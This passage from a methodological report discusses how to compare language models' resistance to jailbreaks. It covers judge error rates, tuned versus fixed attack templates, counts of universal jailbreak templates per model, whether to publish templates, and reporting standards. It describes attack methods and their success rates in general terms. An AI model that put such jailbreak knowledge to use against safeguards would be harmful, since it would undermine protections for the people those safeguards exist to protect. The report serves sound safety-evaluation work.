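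Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to attacks than to plain requests. They may have refused because they recognised the attacks, or they may have failed to understand the altered requests. The judge may also have failed to decode harmful responses. Maple and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish these explanations. Sending harmless requests in the same templates would help, because a model that reacts to the template would refuse those too.

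Chance could explain a small gap in either direction. The hazard percentages are consistent with one response per plain request from each model, or 264 responses per model. At a rate of 11%, the margin of error on the plain-request rate alone is about 4 points. The 3.3-point gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B would be within this margin if the model's plain-request rate was about average.

MLCommons withheld results for individual models in each hazard category because it decided they were too sensitive to publish without margins of error. It says it has not calculated margins yet because each category has only 24 requests, and because the judge returns only a yes or no, so a margin would reflect sampling error but not the judge's uncertainty.

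The choice of attacks makes any comparison between the models less certain. With eleven attacks, it contributes a 95% margin of 3.3 points to the difference between two models if the interaction is 4 points, and 8.4 points if it is 10. A gap of 20 points would be convincing in either case, but a gap of 5 might not be.

A larger problem is that readers cannot use the judge's published error rates to correct the results. When tested against human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of all responses in the benchmark, even from a perfectly safe model. The flag rates reported in the benchmark are far below that, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses there than in the validation set. The validation set contained 859 responses to 15 requests, with most responses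 labelled by one person, and it included no examples of two of the attacks.

MLCommons tries to reduce the effect of judge errors by dividing each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model and converting the ratio to a grade. Division cancels errors that multiply every rate by the same factor, but it doesn't cancel false positives, which add to the rates. Suppose the reference model has a true rate of 5% and another model has 10%, a ratio of 2, which earns the grade "Fair". If the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 14% and 18%. The ratio drops to 1.3, and the second model's grade improves to "Good".

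The benchmark covers many types of attack, but Maple and colleagues kept only the most successful settings of each, so it does not measure how an attack's wording affects the results. It would not show whether two versions of the same attack rank two models differently.

The choice of settings may also have favoured some models over others. The team compared the settings on three models, one of which, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight under test. One attack also used Qwen to write prompts. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's Resilience Gap may be too high. They calculate that leaving out that attack would not change Qwen's grade, but Qwen also influenced the choice of settings for the other attacks.

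### Identical templates or tuned ones

Using identical templates for every model gives the most precise comparison, but attackers can adapt their templates to each model. A fair test with tuned templates uses the same search method and budget for every model, and measures how successful an attacker with those resources would be. The templates can differ between models because finding them is part of the attack.

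Tuning templates requires a second set of requests to test the best one. Suppose a tester tries 30 templates on 30 requests, and each template has a 20% chance of success on every request. By luck alone, the best template would appear to succeed about 35% of the time. Testing it again on new requests removes this bias. Without that step, a model tested with more templates would look less safe even if it were not.

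In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the same 1,500 attack templates, without tuning the templates to any model. They built 1,000 by randomly combining known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. They counted a template as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons.

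| Model | Random variants (of 1,000) | Expert variants (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The models ranked in the same order with both sets of variants, but the size of the gap differed. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini with the random variants and 1.7 times as many with the expert ones. These figures compare shares of variants, not requests, so they measure how easily an attacker could find a reusable template.

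The judge's errors are unlikely to have created the divide between the two pairs of models. It wrongly marked at most 4.6% of any model's failed attacks as successful, far too few to lift a weak variant over the 75% threshold. But it missed 23.6% of successful attacks in the validation sample. At that rate, a variant that succeeded on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count as universal, so the counts of universal variants may be too low.

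The test cannot rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol because both columns contain only zeros. Fixed templates also gave little basis for comparing recent Anthropic models in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, because the templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Almost all confirmed jailbreaks in that study came from attacks that adapted to refusals, so testers also need adaptive attacks for strong models. Identical templates are still the better way to compare how well models resist a given set of attacks.

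### Published templates or withheld ones

If a tester publishes the templates, other researchers can repeat the comparison and look for flaws, but attackers can use the templates and developers can train their models to refuse them. This training distorts a comparison most when only one developer does it, because its model then looks safer than the other even though it may be just as vulnerable to new templates.

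Many testers therefore avoid public texts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 54 models on resistance to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques they used because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones.

Evidence on how much this matters is limited. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which screen prompts for harmful content, on 1,300 public benchmark prompts and 145 new private ones, and reports lower accuracy on the private prompts. The guard models may have learned the public prompts in training, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

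Keeping the templates secret also protects only part of a test. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret but took its 264 requests from a public practice set. Training a model to refuse the plain versions of those requests would lower its unsafe rate on them, which could make its Resilience Gap look larger. MLCommons plans to switch to a private set of requests.

Testing a hosted model also exposes the prompts to the company that runs it. This is one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which it could run while controlling data retention. It keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks. For a comparison that affects purchases or regulation, withholding the templates and allowing outside audits is better than publishing them in full. The public report can still describe how the testers chose the templates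 and give anonymous results for each one.

### What a report should state

Published comparisons often leave out information that readers need. In an audit of papers that used a language model to compare systems, Anand found that 46% reported any uncertainty and about 20% said whether they had repeated the evaluation. A report that compares models on templates should state:

- **The templates and their selection.** The report should give the number of templates, their types and sources, and which models the testers used to select or tune them. If the texts are secret, it should say who can inspect them.
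- **Results by template.** Each model's success rate in each template lets readers see whether one template produced the gap. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* also asks for the best rate, the average and the any-success rate over all variants.
- **The counting rule.** Readers need to know how many attempts and responses each request received, at what temperature, and whether the rate is a share of requests or of responses.
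- **Checks of the judge.** Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.
- **Intervals that include the choice of templates.** These are necessary when the claim extends beyond the templates tested.

Results by template are more informative than a single summary of how much they vary. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* proposes such a summary, the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

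(best rate − average rate) / best rate

For the encoding attack on Mistral 7B, the best of 36 settings succeeded 81% of the time and the average was 15.9%. The difference between the two, divided by the best rate, is 0.80. But many of the settings never worked. Using only the six settings at the most effective level raises the average to 65.7% and lowers the measure to 0.19. A tester could therefore make the same attack look fragile or dependable by choosing which settings to include. Someone who has the success rate for each template can recalculate the measure for any set of them.

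When every template contains the same requests, testers can calculate an interval from the gaps alone. In the invented example, the eight gaps between models A and B average 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The 95% margin of error is 2.36 × 5.5/√8, or 4.6 points, where 2.36 is the multiplier for eight values. The interval runs from 1.4 to 10.6 points. Treating all 8,000 responses from each model as independent would give a margin of only 1.1 points.

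This interval applies to other templates of the same kind, but only for the 1,000 requests tested. To extend it to similar requests, testers can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random sets of both templates and requests from the results and recalculates the gap. If only one template was tested, neither method can estimate how much the gap would change with another, so the report should limit its claim to that template.
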